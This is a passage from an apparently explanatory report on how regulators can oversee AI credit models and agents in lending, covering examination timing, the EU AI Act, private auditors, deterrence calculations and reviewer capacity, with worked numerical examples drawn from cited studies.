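Examining one model and the data behind it costs c. In the example, checking a building rule or looking at results costs nothing.

| Regime | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on using the signal | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy | 2 | 2.5 |
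| Profit of −6 after any bad result | 2 | 2.5 |
| Examination of every model before use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Examination only after a bad result | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Neither ban improves the regulator's average result, though a very cautious regulator might ban the risky policy to rule out the bad outcome. Examining every model before use is worthwhile if c is below 0.75.

In the last regime, the regulator examines the lender only if the lender used the risky policy and the economy turned bad, and punishes it only if it ignored an unfavourable signal. Expecting this, the lender uses the risky policy only after a favourable signal, which happens with probability 3/4. The economy then turns bad with probability 1/3, so the regulator examines the lender with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. This regime beats no regulation for any c below 3.

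Each of these examinations clears the lender, because a lender that obeys the rule gets a bad result only through bad luck. The regulator is therefore tempted to skip them, as it is with audits that find nothing. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator carries out the examinations it promised.

Punishing every bad result makes the lender too cautious. After a favourable signal, the risky policy now earns the lender 6 with probability 2/3 and −6 with probability 1/3, an average of 2, while the conservative policy earns 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative policy and gives up loans that the regulator wanted it to make.

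A milder penalty can solve this. If a bad result left the lender with a profit of zero, the risky policy would earn 4 on average after a favourable signal and nothing after an unfavourable one, so the lender would make the choice the regulator wants. Any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 after a bad result works, and the regulator gets its 2.75 without examining anything. But to find that range, the regulator has to know the lender's profits and how reliable its signal is. If the economy turned out good after 40% of unfavourable signals, a lender left with zero after a bad result would still choose the risky policy, which would earn 2.4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the conservative one. To deter it, the penalty would have to push its profit after a bad result below −0.33, which a cap on fines might rule out. An examination makes the size of the penalty matter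 less, because it spares lenders that were unlucky.

American discrimination law already works similarly. A gap in outcomes between groups leads to scrutiny, and the employer or lender then has to give a business justification for the policy that caused the gap.

### What the saving depends on

Suppose each of the 50 hypothetical lenders introduces one new credit model a year, and examining a model takes 60 person-days. Examining every model before use takes 3,000 person-days, or a year's work for 15 staff. Examining only a quarter of them, after bad results appear, takes 750 person-days. If monitoring each lender's results takes another five person-days a year, the total for this second approach is 1,000 person-days, or a year's work for five staff.

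Staffing for that average is a problem because a recession hits all lenders at once. If they all see the same signal, the regulator faces 50 examinations in one year out of four and none in the others, and staff hired for the average would need four years to clear the backlog. But even an uncertain threat of examination can deter violations. Ignoring an unfavourable signal raises the lender's profit from 1 to 2, while getting caught lowers it from 2 to −6. A one-in-eight chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the advantage, so the regulator could draw seven of the 50 lenders by lot and examine only those.

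The regulator also has to see enough of the harm. By the same calculation, if it noticed only one bad result in ten, the lender would earn 1.2 on average by ignoring an unfavourable signal, more than the 1 it gets for obeying. Loan defaults appear in a lender's accounts, but an applicant who is wrongly refused cannot see whom the lender approved, and a skipped human check may produce no bad result that anyone notices. The regulator still needs random audits for violations that are this hard to see.

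The penalty also has to be credible when the result arrives, which for loans may be years after the decision. In the example, a profit of −6 could mean shutting the lender out of future business, which would not deter a lender that already plans to leave the market. If the regulator could only take away the lender's profit, the chance of getting caught would have to be one in two instead of one in eight.

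An examination after the event has to establish what the lender knew when it chose its policy. If the lender can discard its training data and internal forecasts, it can pass off any violation as bad luck. The regulator should require lenders to store these records with each version of the model, and treat missing records as a violation. As with the targeted descriptions of credit models, the records only need to show the features of the model on which lender and regulator disagree. In the example, they need to show whether the policy is the risky one.

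Finally, society has to be able to tolerate the harm once, because the examination comes too late to prevent it. This hardly matters in the example, where the threat of punishment stops every deliberate violation, but real lenders also make mistakes. If one in five lenders with an unfavourable signal chose the risky policy by mistake, examining every model before use would be the better regime for any c below about 0.21, and this limit rises in proportion to the harm a mistake does. Examining models afterwards is therefore easier to accept in lending, where a lender can reopen a wrongful refusal and pay compensation, than in prescribing, where a mistake can kill a patient.

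Shared models also strengthen the case for checking before use. If five providers supplied all 50 lenders, a fault in one model could affect ten lenders at once. Examining all five models would take only 300 person-days a year, or 1.5 staff.

### How the EU AI Act times its checks

The EU AI Act has rules for all three stages but leaves most outside checking until a system is in use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover credit assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones those rules for credit assessment until 2 December 2027.

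Providers of credit models assess their own models before use. According to *Article 43*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act, biometric systems are the only stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk that may need assessment by an outside body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses, but it must consider whether the assessors have enough capacity.

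The provider also has to enter the system in an EU database, with its purpose, the data it uses and a short account of how it works. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules still has to register it. The 2026 amendment shortened this entry, but the provider must document its reasoning and national authorities can ask to see it. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires deployers to register their use of a system only if they are public bodies or act for one. A regulator of private lenders could therefore find a credit model in the database without learning which lenders had bought it. Requiring each lender to list the models it uses would close this gap with little effort.

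A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the infringement is widespread. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. They can also evaluate a system already in use against any of the Act's requirements, including those on how the provider built it, as Gillis and colleagues note.

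For credit models, then, the Act comes closest to examination after a bad result, but bad results are harder to see under the Act than in the example. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, incidents in financial services require an additional report under the Act only if they involve fundamental rights, as discriminatory loan approvals do. Such discrimination usually shows up only when many decisions are compared, so a provider may never notice an incident to report. A regulator that relies on these reports to decide when to examine a model should also calculate approval gaps itself, so that it has evidence the provider does not control.

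The Act also exempts some older models. If a provider puts a credit model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a private lender has a reason to keep using an old model, or to describe its changes as minor.

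### Updates and AI agents

Checking models before use takes many more staff when lenders update them often. If each of the 50 lenders updated its model every month, examining all 600 versions at 60 days each would take 180 staff. Waiting for bad results takes fewer staff but may come too late to identify the cause. By the time a loan defaults after a year, the lender will have updated the model that approved it 12 times, so the lender has to keep every version and record which one made each decision.

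An approach that needs fewer staff is to examine the update procedure once and let the lender make changes within agreed limits. Gillis and colleagues mention a version of this, in which the regulator looks at how a firm turns any set of training data into a model. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial. If one in 20 of the invented lenders' updates exceeded the limits, the regulator would need nine staff to carry out 30 examinations a year. The limits should apply to the total change since the last examination, because 12 small monthly changes can add up to a different model.

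AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools in a series of steps, are harder to fit into this scheme. When the conditions of use differ greatly from those in training, results depend more on chance, and Gillis and colleagues find that rules on the finished system become more valuable. But an examiner cannot test an agent in every setting it may enter. Examiners can learn more before an agent is used if they concentrate on limits that hold in any setting: which accounts the agent can reach, how much money it can commit, which actions need a person's approval, and whether it logs what it does.

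An agent can also change without learning anything, such as when its deployer connects it to a new tool or the provider of the underlying model replaces that model. The Act's exemption for planned changes does not clearly cover either case. When a provider assesses its own system, it also makes the first judgement on whether a change is substantial. The 2026 amendment gives outside assessors a category for emerging technologies that includes "Agentic AI", but agents in lending need no outside assessment, so the category does not help with them.

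The reporting deadlines are long for a system that acts quickly. An agent that made 10,000 decisions a day could make 220,000 in the 15 days allowed for a report and the seven allowed for a response, unless somebody stopped it. A company that develops both the agent and its underlying model generally reports to the EU AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. A financial regulator in another country, whose lenders use the agent, could hear nothing. It should require its lenders to report such incidents to it directly and to suspend the agent while they investigate.

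*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a two-step decision for systems whose harms nobody can estimate in advance. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. EU countries have to open at least one sandbox for supervised trials by August 2027.

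A trial reduces the harm that society has to tolerate, but it reveals only harms that appear before it ends. Three months would probably be enough to find out whether a lending agent exceeds its limits or skips human checks, but not how many of its borrowers will default. The regulator could let the agent take on more applications once it passes these quick tests, but keep a cap on its total lending until the first borrowers have had time to default.

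## Relying on deployers and outside auditors for part of the monitoring

The regulator is rarely the only one checking a lender's AI system. The lender monitors the model it rents, the provider tests that model before selling it, and a private auditor may inspect both. If the hypothetical regulator could trust these checks, it could do fewer than 14 audits itself. The size of the reduction depends on how much each of the others gains from finding faults and from overlooking them.

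### Meeting the requirement and stopping there

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a provider that sells an AI system to a deployer. The provider decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how easy the system is to audit, for example through documentation and test results. The deployer sees both choices, then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and leaves usable evidence, the regulator fines the provider.

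Deployers insist on a minimum of auditability when they buy a system, and the provider supplies exactly that minimum, because anything more would cost money and make a fine more likely. A deployer then monitors only to the extent that it can use the evidence to claim compensation or back a threat to switch providers. A lender that has built its software and staff training around one provider's model can't credibly threaten to switch, so it has little reason to look for faults. The provider expects this and spends less on preventing faults. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the provider's documents are in order but it prevents less harm than it should.

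In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing. Mitigation of e lowers it to 0.6 − e and costs the provider e²/2. With a fine of 1, a chance p that harm leaves usable evidence, and an extra exposure x from independent audits, the provider's cost is

e²/2 + (0.6 − e) × (p + x).

For a given p, this is lowest at e = p + x, so the provider prevents harm only to the extent that it expects to get caught. The required documentation alone gives p = 0.18, which would leave the probability of harm at 0.42. The deployer's monitoring raises p. It also gives the provider another reason to prevent harm, since a deployer that expects less harm monitors less.

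| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Provider's mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

High switching costs cut the value of the deployer's evidence to a tenth, and easier switching raises it to a half. Even if switching were free, the probability of harm would still be 0.21. In the last row, the independent audit eliminates harm on its own. The example sets x at 1, but 0.42 would be enough, however high the switching costs.

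The same equations show how far a deployer's monitoring can replace independent audits.

| Target probability of harm | Audit exposure needed with high switching costs | Audit exposure needed with easier switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Easier switching can replace a modest audit programme but very little of a thorough one, because deployers stop looking for harm as it becomes rare. It also works only where the deployer suffers from the harm. In the earlier example of a wrongful refusal, the lender bore only a quarter of the total loss. When the model uses that share, easier switching lowers the probability of harm only from 0.41 to 0.36. A regulator of lenders could still require providers to let customers take their data, prompts and test results elsewhere, but this would do more to prevent faults that cause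 loan losses than to prevent unfair refusals.

The other two remedies in the paper are incident reporting and liability. Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on what the provider chose to document. If one incident in five reached the regulator in usable form, and the penalty was as heavy as the ordinary fine, the probability of harm would fall from 0.37 to 0.19 even with high switching costs. In theory, liability for the harm itself works without any of the regulator's evidence, but in practice the injured person needs proof. Burnat and Davidson note that the EU's revised product liability law covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, though a claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made AI claims easier to prove.

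None of these numbers comes from data, and harm falls to exactly zero only because the model makes mitigation so simple. The mechanism is more convincing than the magnitudes. It also suggests that documentation is worth requiring only if it helps to establish violations, however long it is. Doubling the auditability requirement in the example lowers the probability of harm to 0.25, a slightly larger reduction than easier switching achieves.

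### Reports and tips

A deployer that reports no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them. The regulator can find out which by comparing the deployer's reports with its own audits. If auditors find 20 reportable incidents in a lender's files and the lender had reported four of them, the lender is reporting about 20% of its incidents, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The penalty for hiding an incident should be well above the penalty for the incident itself, or lenders will learn to report less.

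Employees can also be a powerful source of evidence. In the invented case, a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to deter a lender from skipping the required human checks. If 20 loan officers know about the missing checks, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving the regulator usable evidence during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, which would deter the lender even without audits.

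Automation makes regulators less likely to learn of skipped checks from staff complaints. If software skips the checks and only two engineers know, the chance that either reports it is 2%. The engineers may also depend on the lender for a job reference, and may not realise that skipping the checks is illegal. A regulator that has relied on staff complaints should therefore expect to need more audits as lenders automate. It could slow the decline in complaints by requiring lenders to tell their staff which checks the law demands, and by protecting employees who complain, whether they work for the lender or the software provider.

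Tips take staff time too, because an auditor has to confirm each serious one. If 50 tips a year took four days each, they would occupy one auditor full time. But a good tip shows the auditor which files to open, so audits based on tips should find violations much more often than random audits.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank supervisors have already tried relying on banks' own models for a central part of their work. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. From 2007, under the international Basel II rules, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Only 45 of 1,603 banks applied to do this, but they made about half of the loans.

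A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and had to validate it every year afterwards. Supervisors examined the models and withheld approval from those they found unsatisfactory. Approval took years because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors could not examine them all at once.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay as a natural experiment. Two banks might lend to the same company in the same year, when supervisors had approved the relevant model at only one of them. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default within a year, but the estimate affected capital only at the bank with the approved model. Estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead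 of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76%.

The rest of the evidence makes an honest mistake unlikely. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The understatement was worse at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Yet the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their numbers, because the estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new approach. The understatement was larger for loans made after the reform, so the incentive probably affected how banks built and used their models, which an examiner looking for a falsified figure could have missed.

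Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals this kind of bias better than reading the model does, but it requires data on many loans. Suppose a bank reports an average default probability of 0.3% when the true figure is 0.4%. A test that wrongly flags an accurate bank 5% of the time needs about 20,000 loans to have an 80% chance of catching the understatement. A single loan portfolio may be too small for that, but a regulator can pool many portfolios. Behn and colleagues got their estimates and default data from the German central bank's credit register, so supervisors had the data they needed for the comparison. The newer Basel III rules limit how far a bank's models can reduce its required capital, which protects against understatement that supervisors miss.

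The invented regulator could use a lender's internal reviews in the same way. If the lender reports that its staff skipped the human check in 0.1% of refusals, but auditors reading a random sample find 1%, the difference suggests that the lender's reports understate how often staff skip the check. The regulator should not use such reports in any formula that sets a lender's fees or audit rate until it has tested them against its own findings.

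### Certifying one's own aircraft

American aviation regulators went further by letting Boeing's own employees do most of the certification. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the government's oversight before the 737 MAX crashes as grossly underfunded, a weakness government inspectors had repeatedly reported.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine industries divide auditing between government and private bodies. It puts the government's auditing staff in American aviation at about 1,800, the highest figure in the comparison, and describes government as heavily involved in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. An agency of that size can still examine very little of what one manufacturer's certifiers approve, so the problem would not have shown up in total staff numbers.

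A more useful measure is the share of delegated findings that government staff examine themselves. Suppose a company's certifiers approve 2,000 items a year and five government engineers can each re-examine 20 of them. The engineers then have at most a 5% chance of discovering a false approval, and by the deterrence condition the penalty has to be at least 19 times the company's gain from it. For an aircraft whose late delivery would cost billions, no plausible fine is that large. The regulator would have to examine many more approvals or reserve the most dangerous ones for its own engineers.

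Company certifiers also have a personal conflict of interest, because they judge the work of the employer that decides whether to promote them. A regulator that delegates certification could reserve the right to approve their appointment and dismissal, and let them contact its staff without going through their managers.

### Changing who pays the auditor

An outside auditor should have more freedom, but not if the firm chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, alongside the experiment on inspection frequency described earlier. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors who cheated could lose their certification, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for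 more than three years in a row.

These rules did not work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements properly cost roughly 40,000 for a typical plant. Auditors evidently skipped some measurements. In ordinary audits, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many reported values were just below it. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly read them.

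The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different auditing system. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

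False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each supports the others. If auditors were only paid more, they could still invent readings, and repeat measurements alone wouldn't stop them wanting a reputation for leniency. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a loan officer considered an application properly, so a regulator of lenders might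 see more honest disagreement between the first auditor and the second.

The deterrence condition shows why these details matter so much. Suppose the law required all 50 invented lenders to buy a yearly audit as thorough as the regulator's own, with a detection probability of 0.6. Honest yearly audits would easily deter the lenders, so the regulator would only have to deter false reports. If an auditor that hides a violation keeps a client worth €40,000 a year in profit, and loses an accreditation worth €1 million if a recheck exposes it, the regulator has to recheck

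0.04 / (0.6 × 1.04) = 6.4%

of the reports, or four a year. That takes 2.4 staff instead of 8.2. But if the accreditation is worth only €100,000, because auditors can easily get it back or find other work, the regulator needs 24 rechecks. It would then do better to abolish the private audits and carry out its own 14.

If a lender can bribe its auditor, the regulator needs 13 rechecks to make the violation unprofitable for the pair, only one fewer than the 14 audits it would carry out without private auditors. The lender earns €2 million from the violation and could share it with the auditor, but together they risk a €10 million fine and losing the auditor's accreditation, worth €1 million. Choosing auditors by lot makes bribery harder to arrange, because neither side knows in advance whom it will be dealing with.

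Fifty private audits a year take 5,875 person-days, the work of more than 29 people, and the lenders pay for them. These annual audits find honest mistakes that 14 random audits would miss. But if a legislature wants only to deter deliberate violations, private audits are an expensive way to save six public posts.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark would give private bodies a larger role. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, which can write rules, monitor its clients and impose fines. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes.

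The main argument for private regulators is that governments can't develop monitoring technology fast enough. Companies that could sell such technology would attract investors and engineers, including some who now work for AI developers. The government would also supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 firms. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that would be among the companies choosing a regulator, but the paper discusses the risks openly. An industry with two or three companies is too small to support competing regulators. Regulators might collude with each other or with their clients, and a government that neglects its oversight will get poor results from private regulators too. The paper cites as a warning the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid to judge risk without formal government oversight or liability for their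 errors.

Under the proposal, the firm still chooses and pays the body that judges it, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. The proposal therefore depends on how well the government can measure outcomes. The government could calculate approval rates for each private regulator's clients from their logs, but a skipped human check may never show up in an outcome.

Supervising a few regulators also saves less work than it appears to. Suppose five private regulators each oversee ten of the 50 lenders, and the government draws one random sample from each group. If all ten lenders in a group are the same size and one skips the check in 1% of its decisions, the violation affects only 0.1% of the group's decisions. To have a 60% chance of detecting it, the government must read 1,145 files from the group, about as many as if it sampled the ten lenders separately. The government can read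 fewer files only if it accepts knowing just each group's average performance.

Competition could provide some of the missing evidence, because a private regulator that loses clients to a more lenient rival has a reason to report that rival. The government should treat such reports like other tips, since a competitor may also have a reason to exaggerate.

### Where public auditors are the better choice

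Private bodies are poorly suited to some audits. Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the auditing themselves where the information is sensitive, checking is costly, the risks are uncertain and people outside the company could be seriously harmed. For the most advanced AI models, they recommend that public bodies carry out tests that need access to a model's internals or could reveal how to misuse it, for example to make a biological weapon. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check companies' management and most of their security, and run standard tests on a model's outputs.

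This recommendation is based on how existing industries divide the work. The study did not measure whether the audits were effective, and the 737 MAX came from one of the industries with the most government involvement. The argument about sensitive information is sound without that evidence, because every additional organisation that holds dangerous test results could leak them, and a private auditor with several clients may pass one company's secrets to another.

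The study estimates that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would take hundreds of public employees. It scales the public auditing staff in other industries to the size of the American AI industry, which was $25 billion in 2024. This gives 100–200 people based on medical devices, 600–900 based on aviation, and 1,250–2,000 based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The range is too wide to show much more than that a few dozen people are too few and that the number depends heavily on which industry AI resembles.

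Most of what a regulator of lenders wants to know is less sensitive. A private auditor can check whether employees reviewed refusals, as long as it protects applicants' data. But anyone who learned exactly how a fraud-detection model works could evade it, so the regulator might have its own staff audit that model and leave the other audits to outsiders.

### Supervising the auditors

Private auditors need supervision too, and many who favour private auditing agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent body to oversee those who audit the most advanced AI developers. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. The paper also proposes standard contract terms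 to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market, but the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations.

The paper also ranks audits in four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, the best that current practice offers, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. A regulator that accepts a private report should therefore ask what the auditor verified and what it took on trust. It should also set a date or an event, such as a new model version, after which the report is no longer valid.

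In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) treat an auditor's independence as a matter of degree. Their scale for who controls the auditor runs from self-review at the bottom, through a separate team in the same organisation and an outside firm paid by the audited company, to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable access rights. The scale would put the usual Gujarat auditors one step below those in the experiment. The paper also grades the evidence, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest it receives on any measure. An auditor chosen by lot is therefore not very independent if the lender could have altered the logs the auditor works from. AI systems used as auditors can also share blind spots with the system they check.

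The invented regulator should start with rechecks that it controls. It should pick reports at random, choose the files itself and send its own staff to read them before the lender or the auditor knows which report was picked. Some of the files should be ones the auditor never saw, because an auditor that wants to hide a violation can avoid the files that contain it. The regulator should also publish how often its findings differ from each auditor's, so that frequent disagreement damages an auditor's reputation even before the auditor loses its accreditation.

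For these rechecks, the regulator needs direct access to the lender's logs, its staff and, if the lender rents its model, the provider. If the regulator has a legal right only to the private auditor's report, it can check the auditor's reasoning but not the facts. The regulator also needs the auditor's working papers, which show whether a missed fault was in a file the auditor read, in one it skipped or in data it never received. The regulator should sanction an auditor that repeatedly misses faults in files it has read, but may have reason to act against the lender if the auditor never received the data.

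The power to remove an auditor is the hardest of these to keep credible. If five firms each audit ten lenders and the regulator removes one, the other four have to take on a quarter more work. The regulator may also have to repeat the removed firm's ten audits, which would take 1,175 person-days, or almost six staff for a year. A regulator that had cut its staff from 8.2 to 2.4 because private auditors were doing the rest could not repeat them, and the auditors would know it. To prepare for a removal, the regulator could license more firms than the market needs, limit each to a small share of the lenders and require all of them to pay into a fund for repeating discredited audits. Without such a reserve, the calculation's figure of €1 million for what an auditor stands to lose is much too high.

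## Keeping up as the number of decisions grows

In the invented example, the regulator needs to check 115 files per audit whether the 50 lenders decide 10 million applications a year or 20 million, because the number of files needed to detect a given fault rate hardly depends on the total. But growth can increase the number of audits needed by making violations more profitable. If each lender handles twice as many applications, it gains €4 million a year by skipping the required human checks, instead of €2 million. With a flat fine of €10 million, the regulator then needs 24 audits instead of 14, but 14 are still enough if the law sets the fine at five times the gain.

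The number of files auditors need to read also depends on whether existing systems get busier or lenders add new ones, because a sample is informative only about decisions made in the same way. Suppose a lender grows fourfold by adding three credit models, and one of the four skips the check in 1% of its decisions. The violation then affects 0.25% of all the lender's decisions, so auditors have to read 458 files instead of 115 for the same 60% chance of finding it.

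Monitoring capacity has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions if the law requires a person to review every decision or limits the total number of errors. Suppose the legislature will accept no more than 1,000 unlawful decisions a year across all lenders. If lenders make ten million decisions a year, that is one in 10,000. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, reviewers who notice 80% of unlawful decisions have to read about 37,000 files without finding one. With 20 million decisions, the permitted rate is half as high and they have to read 75,000. At half a day per file, this takes 94 staff for ten million decisions and 187 for 20 million. A limit on the total is therefore worth the extra staff only for errors so serious that the harm must not grow with the service, such as fatal prescriptions.

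### How long extra capacity lasts

Review load is the number of items that need human review multiplied by the time each takes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works out what happens when it grows by a constant percentage. If the number of items rises by 20% a year and the time per item by 8%, the load grows by g = 1.2 × 1.08 − 1, or about 30%. Starting from W, it reaches W × (1 + g)^t after t years. If capacity stays at C, the load overtakes it after

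t = ln(C / W) / ln(1 + g)

years. Doubling C adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which at 30% growth is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. The gain is the same however much capacity the regulator had to begin with.

| Annual growth of load | Years gained by doubling capacity | Years gained by permanently removing 95% of the load |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 31.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 4.3 |

Hiring the same number of staff each year delays the shortfall but does not prevent it. If capacity grows to C × (1 + a × t) after t years, the load overtakes it when (1 + g)^t = (C / W) × (1 + a × t). On a logarithmic scale, the load rises in a straight line while capacity flattens out, so if a regulator starts with spare capacity, the load overtakes capacity exactly once. A regulator that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 10% of its original staff each year can keep up for 3.9 years if the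 load grows by 30% a year, compared with 2.6 years if it hires nobody. To keep up indefinitely, capacity must grow by at least the same percentage as the load.

Naito limits the argument to areas that meet four conditions: errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish whether an item is correct, a human reviewer or the deploying organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone can submit items. Patent examination, court filings and peer review meet all four. AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff does not meet the fourth, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses.

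The argument also doesn't apply to the invented regulator's audits, because the regulator chooses how many files to read. It applies better to complaints, because AI makes them easy to write and the regulator can't control how many arrive. If tips grew 30% a year for five years, the 50 a year that now occupy one auditor would become 186, enough to occupy almost four.

There is little evidence of sustained growth at this pace. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month, and that trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of papers by 24–89%, but each researcher adopts them only once. Naito estimates that such adoption could raise total volume by 10–27% a year while it spreads, and has no direct evidence that items take longer to review. The calculation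 is more useful for judging a request for staff than for predicting when a particular agency will be overwhelmed. If an agency's load is growing by 30% a year, doubling its staff over three years will only roughly keep up with the work.

### When reviewers have less time

An overloaded office can let a queue build up or spend less time on each item. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) examines how spending less time affects the quality of review, using 1.4 million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by roughly 10–15%. A junior examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence, and an examiner seven pay grades higher gets 23.4.

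The study followed the same examiners through their promotions and controlled for years of service, to separate the effect of review time from that of experience. The office also generally assigns applications at random within each technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, the most laborious ground for rejection. Halving the time raised the share of applications they granted by 9–19 percentage points. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests the additional grants were of below-average quality. Some of the promotions that reduced examiners' time also ended colleagues' checks of their decisions, but others reduced the time without ending the checks.

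Hurried examiners err toward approval because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can give reasons for rejecting it. Hurried audits err in the same direction, because an auditor who finds nothing closes the file. Suppose work pressure lowers the share of faults that the hypothetical reviewers notice from 80% to 60%. An audit of 115 files then detects the violation with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the regulator needs 17 audits instead of 14 to deter lenders. If it doesn't notice the change and keeps running 14, its records will show the usual number of audits even though violations have become profitable.

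### Limiting what comes in

Hiring reviewers raises capacity, while limiting submissions slows the growth of the workload. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each author to two submissions a month. Once submitters reach such a limit, the workload grows only if each item takes longer to review. Naito would combine a limit per verified person with a cap on the hours reviewers spend, so that a surge in submissions lengthens the queue instead of shortening each review.

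When the European Patent Office began charging extra for applications with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Because people adapt to limits in this way, Naito proposes a score based on several countable features, such as pages, claims and references, with extra hurdles for submissions that score high. In simulations, the whole package delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. This advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to evade the score within about six years, which seems likely when a language model can rewrite a text to fit any page limit. The simple limit on submissions is more dependable, and never does worse than hiring alone if it takes no resources away from hiring. All of these results depend on assumed growth rates. Even with the whole package, half of demand exceeds capacity after ten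 years in the median run.

Limits also face legal challenges. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that allowed applicants 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a lawsuit. A financial regulator would find it even harder to refuse a complaint from someone who has lost their home.

A regulator can more easily limit the deployer, for example with a licence that caps the number of decisions a system makes until the people who check it can handle more. If the physicians in Utah's prescription pilot had time for 500 reviews a month, a rule that they review 10% of renewals would imply a cap of 5,000 renewals a month. Writing the cap into the contract would stop the company from processing more renewals than the physicians could check at that rate, though some patients would have to wait for an ordinary appointment.

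### Automated monitoring and false positives

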